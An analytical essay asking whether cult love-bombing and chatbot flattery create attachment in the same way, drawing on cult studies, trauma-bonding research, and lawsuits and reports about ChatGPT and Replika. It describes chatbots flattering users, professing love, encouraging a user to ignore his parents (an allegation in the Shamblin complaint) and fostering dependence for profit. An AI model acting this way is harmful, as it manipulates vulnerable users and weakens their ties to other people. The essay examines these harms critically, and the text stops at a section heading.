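# Love-bombing in cult recruitment and flattery by chatbots: do they create attachment in the same way?

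## What love-bombing and chatbot flattery are

Love-bombing is the practice of giving a newcomer intense attention, affection and praise early in contact. In the literature on cults, several members of a group do this together, to someone they hope will join. The phrase dates from the 1970s and comes from the American branch of the Unification Church, the religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea. ("Cult" is itself a critic's word, and many sociologists write "new religious movement" instead.)

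Chatbots such as ChatGPT also praise their users. They call ordinary ideas excellent and assure users that they acted well, sometimes without good reason. This is part of a wider behaviour called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, affirm or praise users whether or not they have earned it.

In both love-bombing and chatbot flattery, a person receives a great deal of approval in a short time. The question is whether that approval creates attachment in the same way. Attachment is a bond to a particular person or thing. Someone who is attached seeks closeness to it, turns to it for comfort and feels distress at losing it. If the process is the same in both cases, half a century of writing about cult recruits is a guide to what may happen to chatbot users. If it isn't, people who rely on the analogy will look for the wrong danger. For example, a parent may watch for a recruiter's plan or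 a sudden coldness, find neither, and conclude that all is well.

### Where the phrase comes from

The movement that coined the phrase had about 500 American members in 1971 and about 5,000 by the end of the decade, most of them in their early twenties. In 1976, a week after Moon spoke at Yankee Stadium, Time's *The Darker Side of Sun Moon* applied the phrase to the "smiles, friendly pats and handholding" with which members reassured converts. Since these converts had already joined, love-bombing in this early use was mostly something members did for one another, not a way to win over strangers.

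Members of the movement used the language of love-bombing cheerfully. Christopher Edwards, a Yale philosophy graduate, met the group in Berkeley in the summer of 1975 and later wrote a memoir, *Crazy for God*, which The New York Review of Books discussed in October 1979. At the group's camp in Boonville, north of San Francisco, he played a volleyball game without clear rules while the teams chanted "Bomb with Love" and "Blast with Love". The mayhem angered him at first, but then he shouted along and felt his tensions slip away. The chants suggest that members were not ashamed of the practice. Yet Edwards also learned love-bombing as a skill to use on prospective recruits, with flattery, a constant smile and a gaze aimed two inches behind the other person's eyes. He wrote the memoir after a deprogrammer had seized him. Parents hired deprogrammers to take members out of groups by force and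 argue them out of the faith. By 1979 Edwards was lecturing against cults. His memoir is good evidence of how the practice looked to a recruit, but weaker evidence of what his hosts intended.

Critics had already taken up the phrase. Stellway (1979), in *Cultic Conversion*, used it for the opening of a five-phase model of how cults make converts. At this stage, smiling devotees surround guests at a dinner or lecture, shower them with compliments and describe the group as a close family. Stellway, a sociologist writing for Christian readers, based the model on features shared by five groups, among them the Unification Church and the People's Temple, and warned that it did not fully describe any of them. By 1984 the phrase was familiar enough for the British sociologist Eileen Barker to use it, in quotation marks, in a chapter title of *The making of a Moonie*.

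Today most people probably know the term "love-bombing" from advice about couples. *What is love bombing, and what does it look like?*, from the hospital network Nebraska Medicine, describes one partner who lavishes flattery and attention on the other so that the other becomes "deeply attached" and stays however badly the partner behaves. An article in the New Statesman criticizes the loose use of such terms on social media for behavior that is merely unkind. The term gained two features when it moved from groups to couples. A single person now does the love-bombing, and many writers add a later phase of devaluation, in which affection gives way to punishment.

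### Singer's definition, part by part

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, gave the fullest account of love-bombing in the older sense. She had interviewed American soldiers about their treatment as prisoners in the Korean War, and from the late 1960s she applied what she had learned about brainwashing to religious groups. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), written with Janja Lalich, she called love-bombing "a coordinated effort, usually under the direction of leadership". Long-standing members flood recruits and newer members with flattery, "verbal seduction", affectionate but usually nonsexual touching, and attention to their every remark, starting as soon as a recruit shows any interest. Singer described this as feigned friendship and a "deceptive ploy" behind many successful recruitment drives.

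The definition has five parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Coordination is the easiest for an outsider to see. In Edwards's account, nobody left him alone during his first weekend, and a seasoned member stayed with each recruit around the clock. A newcomer then hears the same opinion of himself from everyone in the room. Singer also claimed that leaders "usually" direct the practice. Edwards's account partly supports this, since the movement taught him the smile and the gaze.

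It is much harder to establish whether the affection was feigned. By his fourth week Edwards had given the group his "one oh-oh", its term for one hundred per cent, and took pride in welcoming newcomers. Barbara Underwood, who raised money for the movement for four years, still wrote of brothers and sisters "bound in eros" after leaving it. Members like these may well have meant the smiles they were taught to give. But by Edwards's account, his hosts plainly misled him about who they were. For weeks they let him think that he had found a caring community and said nothing of Moon. Singer's wording does not distinguish this kind of deception from pretending affection.

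In love-bombing, the affection comes early, at the first sign of interest, and its aim is recruitment. Scharff, a former member, bluntly described this aim as "luring and locking" in *Autobiography of a Former Moonie*. Luring began with a first contact, continued through a series of small commitments and then a workshop that isolated and pressured the recruit, and ended when the recruit agreed to stay on.

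Singer's definition leaves out attachment and the later withdrawal of affection, which became part of the idea when the term was applied to couples. Singer credits love-bombing with bringing people into a group, but a person can join without becoming attached to anyone in it, or become attached to a member without joining.

There are also reasons to discount Singer's authority somewhat. Richardson's *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements* places her among the "second generation" of brainwashing theorists, who held that affection and guilt could replace the physical force used in the prison camps. Another sociologist, Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, regards the issue of coercive persuasion as an ideological "superstructure" that obscures a conflict between the new movements and established norms and institutions. The American Psychological Association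 had asked Singer to chair a task force on the subject, and in May 1987 one of the association's boards rejected its report for lack of scientific rigour. Singer reworked much of that material into the book. Her definition is still a useful account of what critics mean by love-bombing, but it does not show that love-bombing works, and the phrase "many successful recruitment drives" does not give a success rate.

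### Sycophancy and flattery

The fullest attempt to define chatbot flattery comes from communication research. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI sycophancy as a tendency to excessively or uncritically validate, amplify or go along with a user's assertions. It distinguishes between informational sycophancy, which concerns facts, cognitive sycophancy, which concerns judgements, and affective sycophancy, which concerns feelings.

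Much sycophancy is agreement without praise. For example, a chatbot may begin with a counter-argument and abandon it once the user pushes back, a pattern the same paper calls "position collapse". Flattery is the part of sycophancy that praises the user's ideas, qualities or worth. A man might outline a plan to sell hand-drawn maps by subscription, and the chatbot might reply that the plan is brilliant and that few people would have spotted the gap in the market. He can check this praise of his idea by trying to sell some maps. A woman might describe a quarrel with her sister and be told that she has shown rare patience and a generous heart. The chatbot is praising her as a person, based only on her side of the story, and she has no obvious way to check whether the praise is true. Praise of a person is closer to what Edwards met at Boonville, where his hosts made him feel loved before they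 knew much about him.

In the research on human relations that Du and colleagues review, flattery is excessive and often strategic praise, meant to gratify someone's vanity and win a benefit for the flatterer. They argue that a chatbot has no intentions or self-interest. Its sycophancy comes from its training data, its design and what its developers optimise for. Developers can, for example, train a model on human feedback, which adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly. By the strict definition, a chatbot therefore cannot flatter. In ordinary usage, excessive praise counts as flattery whatever the motive, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes the shared word as proof that the underlying process is the same.

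Du and colleagues list other differences, several of which bear on Singer's definition. Human flattery often has an audience, whereas a chatbot praises one user in private, with no bystanders to endorse the praise or laugh at it. Skilled human flatterers create openings for praise, while chatbots mostly wait until the user has stated a view or a feeling. Chatbots cannot touch the user, and in text they cannot smile or make eye contact. But a chatbot outdoes any recruiter on one item of Singer's list, attention to every remark, because it answers each one at any hour. The paper is theoretical and draws on other people's studies. Its description perhaps fits general assistants such as ChatGPT better than companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies sell as friends or partners.

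### Liking, trust, dependence and attachment

Most of the disagreement about both practices is about what the affection produces, and writers often measure one effect and claim another. Liking is a favourable opinion of someone or something. Trust is a readiness to rely on what another says or does. Dependence is being unable to manage easily without something, whatever one feels about it. Each can exist without attachment. A person can like a shopkeeper and not notice when the shop changes hands, trust a timetable, or depend on a landlord he detests. A child may also be attached to a parent he has good reason not to like or trust.

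The evidence on computer flattery mostly concerns liking. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people felt better and gave higher ratings after a computer praised them, even when they recognised the praise as insincere or inaccurate. This suggests that flattery can work even when people see through it. But feeling better and giving higher ratings at the end of an experiment doesn't show that people have formed a bond with the computer. Du and colleagues say only that constant validation "may encourage" emotional dependency.

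Research on cults also uses a term that could be mistaken for attachment. According to Psychiatric Times, a study of 308 former members of 101 groups produced the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, which sorts the features of cultic environments under compliance, exploitation, mind control and "anxious dependency". The last category concerns dependence rather than attachment. All the data also came from former members, and people who stayed, or who drifted away after a pleasant weekend, might have described the bond quite differently.

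A measure of attachment would have to cover at least the three signs in the definition: whether the person seeks out this particular other when there is nothing practical to gain, turns to it when frightened or upset in preference to whoever else is at hand, and suffers when it goes away. It should also test whether a substitute would do, since someone who switches from one chatbot to a rival in an afternoon and feels no loss was using the first out of habit or convenience. Hours of use don't measure any of this. To show that praise caused the bond, a researcher would also need to measure attachment before and after the praise, and compare the results with those of people who had similar contact but less praise.

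Edwards's story shows how hard it is to read signs of attachment after the fact. When the deprogrammer's men took him, he screamed for his "Heavenly Father" to save him, and a year of psychotherapy followed. He may have been distressed at the separation, but anyone would have been terrified in his position, because two large men had climbed into the car and pinned his arms on behalf of someone he had learned to regard as Satan. It is also unclear whom he was attached to. His hosts supplied the affection, but by then he was loyal to the group and to Moon, who, by Edwards's account, surveyed his followers "with indifference". Underwood's "fleeting impulses to return" after she had left are a clearer sign of attachment, though a weaker one. A chatbot user who forms a bond is more likely to form it with the source of the praise.

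### The two practices side by side

| | Love-bombing | Chatbot flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the affection | Several members together, usually under leaders' direction | One system, in a private exchange |
| To what end | To recruit the newcomer | No purpose (a claim to be tested) |
| When | From the first sign of interest, most intensely in the first days | At any point, mostly after the user states a view or feeling |
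| On what conditions | Freely at first, then more for joining in | Few: it tends to follow whatever the user brings |
| What follows | Isolation, indoctrination and demands for commitment | More of the same, never withdrawn (a claim to be tested) |

The love-bombing entries on conditions and on what follows combine two accounts. Edwards got extra flattery, hugs and sweets for taking part in the group's activities, so the acceptance that seemed free to him was conditional from quite early on. According to Stellway, the group next separates recruits from family and friends, then teaches them that the self is nothing and the group is everything, and then asks for some act of commitment that requires sacrifice.

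Two of the entries for chatbots are common assumptions about the technology. "No purpose" is true of the system if Du and colleagues are right, but the company that builds it has purposes. "Never withdrawn" is true only if a chatbot keeps behaving the same way over time, which is an empirical question.

These entries bear on three views of the comparison. The first is that warm, repeated affirmation creates attachment whatever its source, so recruits and chatbot users become attached in the same way. The second is that the two differ in kind, because love-bombing creates attachment through a recruiter's purpose and the later withdrawal of affection, and a chatbot has neither. The third is that affection explains less in both cases than people suppose, and attachment comes mostly from the person's circumstances and whatever else the group or chatbot provides.

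## The view that both bind people in the same way

On the first view, a newcomer at a cult's camp and a person typing to a chatbot go through the same thing. Someone who is lonely or between stages of life meets a stranger who tells them they are special and seems to understand them. This feels good, so they come back. After enough visits, they prefer the stranger's company to that of people who praise them less. The sequence doesn't depend on what the stranger wants or whether the stranger is human.

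The best evidence from cults is the story of a woman who did not want to join, thought the doctrine was ridiculous and knew what her hosts were doing.

### A sceptic at Camp K

Geri-Ann Galanti, an anthropologist studying deprogramming, decided she should see the "programming" first. She spent a weekend at Camp K, a Unification Church training camp in the mountains of Northern California, posing as a schoolteacher who had come across the church by chance. She published her account in 1984.

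Galanti looked for hunger and lack of sleep, which she thought might be the tools of brainwashing, and found neither. She stayed in bed until she felt like getting up, at half past eight or nine, and ate three meals a day with snacks in between. Edwards's hosts in 1975 had kept quiet about Moon for weeks, but the members who met Galanti told her straight away which church it was and had her sign a release that named it. Their openness made her less guarded. She sat through three lectures a day, silently criticising them, and left with her beliefs intact.

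The praise had more effect on Galanti. One morning a member named Jane told her that she was one of the most open people Jane had ever met, someone who put up no defences. Galanti immediately thought of the words "love bombing", but then thought that she really was open and that Jane probably meant it. "Emotionally, I bought it," she wrote. She had good reason to doubt the compliment, because she was deceiving Jane by being at the camp under a false identity.

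The dance is an even clearer case. Galanti had mentioned that she liked to dance when she introduced herself to the group. That night the others urged her to choreograph their number for the talent show. She had about five minutes to invent a dance and teach it to fifteen people, and she thought the result was simple and rather silly. After the show and throughout the next day, at least a dozen people told her how great it was. She knew that it wasn't, but the praise still felt good because dancing mattered to her. Galanti's hosts had created an occasion to praise her by finding out what she cared about and giving her a task in it that she could not fail.

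Some of the flattery failed because Galanti found it too obvious. John, whom the group called her "spiritual father", said he used to be a teacher too and kept insisting on how alike they were. Other members told her she looked familiar or reminded them of a relative. Seeing through a technique protected her here but not in the other cases, perhaps because she wanted to be open and to dance well but had no particular wish to resemble John.

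When Galanti arrived, she thought there was nobody at the camp she would want as a friend. Two and a half days later she had "developed a few attachments", especially to Jane and another woman, Susan. She felt guilty for deceiving them, even though she knew they were trying to get her to join. A friend who had once been a member picked her up at the end of the weekend, and almost the first thing Galanti said was that she'd had a great time and needed reminding what was so bad about the Moonies. The next day she interviewed a former deprogrammer. When Galanti asked what a deprogramming involved, the woman said it was exactly what she had been doing with her. Galanti was shocked, because she had not thought she needed it.

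Galanti concluded that the group appealed to people's feelings first and addressed their beliefs later. Guests who had enjoyed the weekend and made friends would stay for the seven-day seminar, where the ordinary pressure of living among people who all agreed would begin to change their beliefs. On this account, affection persuades newcomers to stay, but other influences convert them.

Galanti's weekend supports the first view because she lacked most of what is supposed to make recruits vulnerable. She had thirteen years of higher education, firm opinions, a professional reason for suspicion and a lift home. If praise could move her in a weekend, it could presumably do more to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for a year. Experiments on insincere praise suggest that it can work even on people who doubt it. If it worked on Galanti despite her doubts, knowing that a chatbot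 has no feelings may not protect a user much either.

### The same steps with a chatbot

In 2025, after a series of updates that increased its use, ChatGPT began to act like a friend and confidant. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the chatbot told users that it understood them and that their ideas were brilliant. Galanti's hosts told her roughly the same two things, that they knew what she was like and that her dance was great.

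Lonnie DiNello, whom The Boston Globe (2025) interviewed, is the user whose experience most resembles Galanti's. DiNello is estranged from much of her family after what she describes as an abusive upbringing. She calls her group of AI companions on ChatGPT her family and has hung a portrait of herself with them above her nightstand. They reassure her at any hour and often tell her that they love her. "Maybe that's just code," she says, but it is no less real to her. Like Galanti with Jane, she could explain the affection as something less than love, but the explanation did not take away the feeling.

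Austin Gordon, whose suicide is the subject of another suit against OpenAI, started using ChatGPT in 2023 to write silly stories and ask questions such as how much a rhinoceros weighs. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, just to see what would happen, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." Its messages were much warmer when he later turned to it after a break-up. "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do," it wrote in an exchange that 404 Media reported, and it invited him to come back whenever he needed to.

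Micky Small also began with practical help, in her case with writing projects. By her account in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she was soon spending ten or more hours a day talking to the chatbot, which called itself Solara. Like Galanti, she had doubts but stayed. She repeatedly asked the chatbot whether what it told her was real, and it never backed down.

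Some chatbot users also show signs of the guilt and concern that Galanti felt towards Jane and Susan. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a user named James came to believe ChatGPT was sentient and needed rescue. He spent $900 on a computer where it could run outside OpenAI's control, and kept the plan secret because he feared the company would shut it down. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a milder example, involving people with no delusion. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and some of them told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Their job was to look for faults in the product, so they were about as well placed as Galanti to keep their distance.

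### The Shamblin case

The most serious claims about attachment to a chatbot come from lawsuits. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center, an American law firm, brought seven suits against OpenAI over people who had died by suicide or suffered severe delusions after using ChatGPT. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. Landymore's *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* describes the plaintiffs' allegations, which are not court findings.

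According to the complaint, Shamblin had stopped answering his parents' calls because he was stressed about finding a job. ChatGPT assured him that this was right and suggested that he silence his phone. Later he felt guilty for missing his usual birthday call to his mother, and ChatGPT replied that he owed nobody his presence "just because a calendar said 'birthday'". When he had not left home for days, his worried parents asked for someone to check on him. He complained to ChatGPT, which called the check "violating", advised him not to answer his parents and told him "i got you". It called him "bro", promised that it would always be there and said that it loved him, which it was still saying in the hours-long conversation before his death.

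If the complaint is accurate, the case closely fits the sequence described by the first view. Shamblin was between stages of life, found something that always took his side, turned to it when he was upset and came to prefer it to his family. But little of the quoted material is flattery in the strict sense, because ChatGPT hardly praised his ideas or qualities. It agreed with decisions he had already made and told him it loved him. The case is therefore evidence that affection and agreement together can create attachment, but it doesn't show what compliments do.

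OpenAI's reply to an earlier suit gives some idea of its position. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT acted as their son's "suicide coach". According to PolitiFact, the company called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility for the harm his parents allege. That reply concerned different conversations and does not address the Shamblin family's claims.

In December 2025 PolitiFact described the seven November suits as ongoing, and more have followed. In March 2026 the law firm Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026) sued on behalf of Michele Lantieri, who had a psychotic episode after five weeks of using ChatGPT. The firm's announcement quotes the chatbot as telling her "You're loved here. And I'm not going anywhere." On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed suits, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five more from private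 plaintiffs that week. The states accuse OpenAI of a wide range of illegal conduct, much of it similar to what they had recently accused Meta of, so their suits should not be counted as eight more cases like Shamblin's.

### Who calls it love-bombing

Amanda Montell, a linguist who studies the rhetoric of cults, told TechCrunch that ChatGPT was "definitely" doing some love-bombing, much as "real cult leaders" do. She reasoned that cult leaders want to seem "the one and only answer" to a person's problems, and that ChatGPT gives the same impression. Landymore reports her remarks alongside the Shamblin allegations.

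Montell's idea of love-bombing is looser than Singer's because it doesn't require a group. In *Cultish*, an interview in Psychiatric Times, she called a toxic relationship "a cult of 1" and listed love-bombing among the techniques that prolong the bond. If one partner can love-bomb another, it is easy to extend the idea to a chatbot. Her reason also has more to do with exclusiveness than with praise. A friend can admire someone extravagantly and still encourage him to spend time with his family.

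Her statement is the plainest among specialists on cults. Steven Hassan, who has written about cults for decades, is also interested in AI. But *Rapid Advancements in VR and AI* (Hassan, 2025) is a wide-ranging conversation about virtual reality, AI and neuroscience, and it neither supports nor weakens her comparison.

Campaigners have applied the term "love-bombing" to Replika, a companion chatbot. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about it with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, told a reporter that Replika's bots were "love-bombing users" by sending emotionally intimate messages early on to get them hooked (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). The Tech Justice Law Project's summary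 of the complaint, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), alleges that the app's humanlike design induces "emotional dependence" and deceives users into "unhealthy attachments", but it does not use the term "love-bombing".

Replika resembles love-bombing more closely than ChatGPT does, because its affection comes early and with little prompting. Within minutes of starting a conversation, a writer for The Monitor Magazine had been called "amazing", complimented many times and told several times that the bot loved them. Chow cites 2023 research in which Replika's bots tried to speed up relationships by giving presents and bringing up confessions of love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. The complaint also describes sales techniques. For example, a bot sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who clicks on it is invited to buy the premium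 version.

Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier said she hoped to give lonely people a supportive friend. She had answered other criticisms by saying that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from companies that offer AI companions about their advertising, safety and handling of data (*Order to File a Special Report*, 2025), but this demand was not a ruling on the Replika complaint.

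Hiner's remark is awkward for the first view. He calls the messages love-bombing partly because he thinks they are meant to get users hooked. His colleague Ava Smithing likewise told The Independent that Replika uses artificial intimacy "to make users emotionally dependent for profit". Both agree with the first view that recruits and users are in a similar position, but they are describing a scheme and don't treat its purpose as irrelevant, and their complaint would be much weaker if it were.

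### What the resemblance can prove

The accounts above show that recruits and chatbot users hear similar words and report similar feelings. But the same feeling can have different causes, just as running and fever both make people sweat. The first view is right only if praise causes the attachment in both cases.

Galanti's weekend can't settle this, because praise was only part of it. She also sang, played volleyball, ate well, performed on a stage and spent two and a half days in beautiful country with friendly people about her age or younger. She says the games made everyone feel like children again, with no responsibilities. She might have grown fond of two fellow campers at a secular summer camp without any compliments. The chatbot accounts have the same weakness. Small relied on ChatGPT for her writing before she spent her days with it, and DiNello values having her companions there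 at night. Some experiments on repeated affirmation are designed to separate the effect of praise from these other influences.

It is also uncertain how many of these people were attached in the full sense. Galanti uses the word, but she describes liking and guilt. She went home on schedule and does not report missing anyone. The chatbot evidence for attachment is, surprisingly, stronger. DiNello gets comfort from her companions, and Shamblin, if the complaint is right, turned to ChatGPT in his distress instead of to his parents. Small's distress is harder to classify. CBS News describes her shaking and sobbing at a beach where ChatGPT had told her she would meet her soulmate. She was grieving for a nonexistent person she believed in because of ChatGPT, rather than for ChatGPT itself.

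Some of the best-known chatbot cases differ from Galanti's in a more basic way. Michigan Public also tells the story of Brooks, a Toronto man who contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States about cybersecurity threats that ChatGPT claimed he had discovered. He became less certain when nobody answered, and he stopped believing the claims after he put them to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually told him that they were impossible. Brooks was held largely by a belief, which contrary evidence undid. Galanti had no such belief, and she grew fond of her hosts even though she knew the relevant facts throughout. DiNello's case is like hers in this respect. Praise of Brooks's ideas may have made the false discovery more attractive, but that is different from becoming attached to whoever gives the praise, and people who hold the first view tend to confuse the two.

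The direction of cause is also uncertain. By the plaintiffs' own account, Shamblin had stopped answering his parents before ChatGPT approved of it. Worsening depression may lead a young man both to withdraw from his family and to talk to a chatbot for hours. Even if the chatbot's praise didn't create the attachment, the chatbot could still have made matters much worse, which is roughly what the suit alleges.

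Lawsuits also select for the worst outcomes, since people who enjoyed a chatbot's compliments for a month and then lost interest don't sue. Families who do sue have reason to quote the most damaging messages from what may be thousands of pages. CBS News found its five interviewees in a support group for people who say that AI fuelled their delusions. That group and a sister group for friends and relatives have just over 300 members worldwide. Galanti's account has roughly the opposite bias, since she went in determined to resist, although she was also writing for readers who already thought ill of the church. Her story and Shamblin's can show that strong effects are possible at either end of the range of vulnerability, but not how often praise leads to attachment among the many people in between, such as guests who came for a free dinner or users who wanted help with a cover letter. Logs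 of ordinary users' chats are a better source for that than any complaint.

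## The view that love-bombing needs a purpose and a later withdrawal

Galanti went home after two and a half days at Camp K, so on the second view she saw only the first half of love-bombing. The early affection prepares the newcomer for a later stage, when the group turns cold or frightening and the member, who has come to count on its warmth, struggles to get it back. This later stage is what binds people, and a chatbot that keeps praising its users just as much never reaches it.

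### Archer's test

In a 2017 article for Psychology Today, the psychiatrist Dale Archer turned this idea into a practical test for telling love-bombing from the ordinary extravagance of a new romance. The two can look identical for weeks, so he advised watching what happens once the pair are officially a couple. If the lavish affection continues indefinitely, the partner's actions match his words and no devaluation phase follows, "it's probably not love bombing". Archer said so much attention might get annoying, but he didn't think it unhealthy in itself.

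Devaluation is the second of three phases that Archer calls idealisation, devaluation and discard. Cleveland Clinic says that in the idealisation phase, the love-bomber showers a partner with affection until the partner lets their guard down. In the devaluation phase, the love-bomber becomes more demanding, gets upset about being left out of plans and may try to limit the partner's contact with friends and family. Shouting or silence may also replace affection. In the discard phase, the love-bomber leaves the partner, but sometimes comes back and starts again.

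A chatbot that never stopped praising the user would meet two of Archer's conditions, since its affection would continue and it would never turn on the user. It is less clear that its actions would match its words. ChatGPT told Michele Lantieri that it was not going anywhere, but OpenAI can retire a model at any time.

Archer's test classifies relationships but doesn't explain what causes attachment. Suppose two women each spend a month with a doting new boyfriend, and in the second month one of the men turns cruel. Only that man was love-bombing by Archer's test, yet the two women might have been equally attached at the end of the first month. Supporters of the second view must explain what the cruelty adds if they are to show that the early affection is not enough.

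### Whether cults follow the same sequence

Archer writes about couples, and the evidence for the same sequence in cults is uneven. Alexandra Stein, a social psychologist who once belonged to a political cult in Minneapolis, likens cult leaders to the controlling boyfriend who starts out charming and ends up isolating and threatening his victim. She makes the comparison in *Political Cults and the Use of Cultic Tactics* (2022), a statement for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. She says that the Unification Church had members beat and slap each other and themselves in long sessions, and that recruits to the Proud Boys, a far-right group, submit to a beating by other members. In both groups, she argues, the violence alternates with expressions of acceptance.

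These examples are evidence of a devaluation phase, but they don't establish that love-bombing came first or how many members experienced both. Stellway's model of conversion comes closer to showing that sequence, because early compliments are followed by the lesson that the self is nothing. However, the model is a composite, not a record of any one group.

The discard phase fits cults poorly. An abusive partner may end the relationship, whereas a cult usually wants to keep its members and punishes those who leave. Stein describes leaders who demote and purge their lieutenants, but the group usually threatens ordinary members with shunning if they leave.

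### Stein's account of fear and refuge

*Terror, love and brainwashing* (Stein, 2017) gives the fullest theory of why love-bombing binds people. It builds on attachment theory, which John Bowlby proposed to explain why people form strong bonds with particular others and suffer when they lose them. Ordinarily, a frightened child runs to a parent, calms down and goes back to playing.

The psychologist Mary Main extended Bowlby's theory to children whose parent frightens them. Such a child needs to approach the parent for comfort but has reason to keep away. Kindred Media's *How We Succumb to Totalist Organizations* (2021) describes the result, disorganised attachment, as a no-win situation in which the child approaches the parent and withdraws inwardly at the same time.

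Stein argues that cults put adults in the same position. Stein (2017), in *Fright without solution?*, a review of a BBC documentary, illustrates the process with a tiny group that Aravindan Balakrishnan ran from a flat in Brixton, London. A cult first cuts the follower's ties to family and friends. Even Katie Morgan-Davies, who grew up in Balakrishnan's group, was cut off in this way. She did not know that he and another member were her parents, and nobody but him could cuddle her. The cult then fills the follower's time with meetings, work, study or prayer, while the leader keeps her afraid of the outside world, of punishment or of her own failings. Balakrishnan beat the women in his group and warned that terrible things would happen to them if they escaped.

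By this point the frightened follower can turn only to the leader or the group. But they are also causing her fear, so turning to them doesn't end it, and she keeps seeking comfort from them. Stein calls the result a disorganised or trauma bond, and adds that chronic fear can produce dissociation, a frozen state in which the follower cannot think about her situation and so cannot see what is causing her fear.

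Isolation is essential to this account because a follower who could ring her sister might calm down and start to doubt the group. In a passage from her book that Naidoo quotes in *The interior world of the cult*, Stein says that isolation is the key experience of membership. She therefore rejects the common idea that cults attract people by offering community. She also argues that the group tries to produce disorganised attachment in followers, whatever their earlier attachments were like.

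Stein's theory supports the second view less than it first seems to. The theory requires fear, but a leader can cause fear without withdrawing affection. He could be kind to his followers every day and still keep them terrified of the outside world. The theory doesn't strictly require a purpose either, since a parent can frighten a child through illness or a violent temper without planning to. A purpose may explain why a group isolates and frightens people so consistently, but a follower's reaction depends on what happens to her.

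The evidence for the theory comes largely from people who left such groups, including Stein herself. They can describe the fear and the clinging in detail, but those who have since concluded that their group was abusive may remember the early months as more frightening than they were. People who were never frightened also have less reason to tell their stories.

### Traumatic bonding

The Canadian psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter developed a similar theory, called traumatic bonding, about women who stay with violent partners or go back to them. In their theory, the bond forms under two conditions. The first is an imbalance of power. The dominated partner thinks less and less of herself and comes to believe that she cannot manage alone, which makes her more dependent. The second is that the abuse is intermittent. After a violent episode the man apologises, promises to change and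 declares his love. His kindness is an unusually strong reward for staying because it relieves distress that he caused.

The theory also holds that as the woman's fear subsides after she leaves, she thinks more about the good times and less about the violence. Dutton and Painter compare the bond to an elastic band that stretches as she moves away and then snaps her back.

Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. The women gave interviews and filled in questionnaires soon after leaving and again six months later. Henderson's thesis, *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not* (1994), gives more detail on 63 of these women, who were on average 31 years old and had spent eleven and a half years in the relationship.

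The women rated how their partner had treated them before, during and after the first, worst and last incidents, on a scale from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Intermittency for each incident was the gap between the ratings during and after it. A beating rated −5 and followed by treatment rated +4 would score 9, while one followed by treatment rated −4 would score only 1. Another questionnaire measured the women's continuing emotional involvement by asking how far statements such as "Without him I have nothing to live for" matched their feelings.

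*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* found that women's attachment had fallen by only about 27% after six months. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still were, with intermittency and changes in the balance of power among the strongest predictors. This is a strong result for a psychological study of this kind, and the best evidence that a bond can survive mistreatment.

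The study is weaker evidence that the mistreatment created the bond. Every woman in it had left an abusive partner, so Dutton and Painter could compare more erratic abusers with less erratic ones, but they couldn't compare abusers with steadily kind men. The women also rated their partners from memory. A woman who still longed for a man might remember his apologies as warmer than they were, which would raise his intermittency score. This problem follows from the theory itself, in which the bond changes how women remember the relationship.

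The study also gives little support to the idea that the bond draws women back to their partners. Henderson reports that only 6% had returned after six months, compared with 22% to 78% in other studies over a similar period. She suggests that counselling may have contributed to the low rate. Whatever the reason, a woman can remain strongly attached to a man without going back to him.

Henderson also rated 87% of the women as having a general attachment pattern that involves a low view of oneself, and only 8% as mainly secure. Outside clinical samples, 50 to 60% would normally be secure. This could mean that insecure people are more likely to form such bonds, which would count against Stein's claim that the system works on people whatever their history. But Henderson based her ratings on interviews given after the abuse, so the abuse could equally have made the women insecure.

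Dutton and Painter could not compare steady affection with affection mixed with punishment, but a 1955 experiment by Fischer, cited by Henderson, did so in dogs. Dogs that people sometimes indulged and sometimes punished became more oriented towards humans than dogs that people always indulged. If the same is true of human adults, steady affection produces a weaker bond than affection mixed with punishment, which would support the second view. But a dog depends on its keeper for food and cannot leave, so the result may not apply to people.

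More recent work adds detail but does not test the view any better. For *The Invisible Abuser* (2025), the Cambridge criminologist Mags Lesiak interviewed 18 women who had suffered repeated domestic violence. She chose women who were economically independent and had often lived apart from their abusers, so that money and housing would not explain the attachment. According to the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims*, many described classic love-bombing at the start, then cruelty mixed unpredictably with renewed warmth. Most of the women still wanted to go back after the relationships had ended, and three had moved to another city to make that less likely.

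Lesiak concludes that the men create the bond deliberately. But she interviewed only the women, so her interviews are better evidence of what the men did than of what they intended. She also had no comparison group. A woman who was love-bombed for a month and left at the first insult would have been outside the study, though her case would show whether early affection alone creates a lasting bond.

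*Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* acknowledges that there is no widely accepted theory of how abusers bind their victims to themselves. The field is therefore less settled than the confident language about "trauma bonds" suggests.

### What the theories predict for a chatbot

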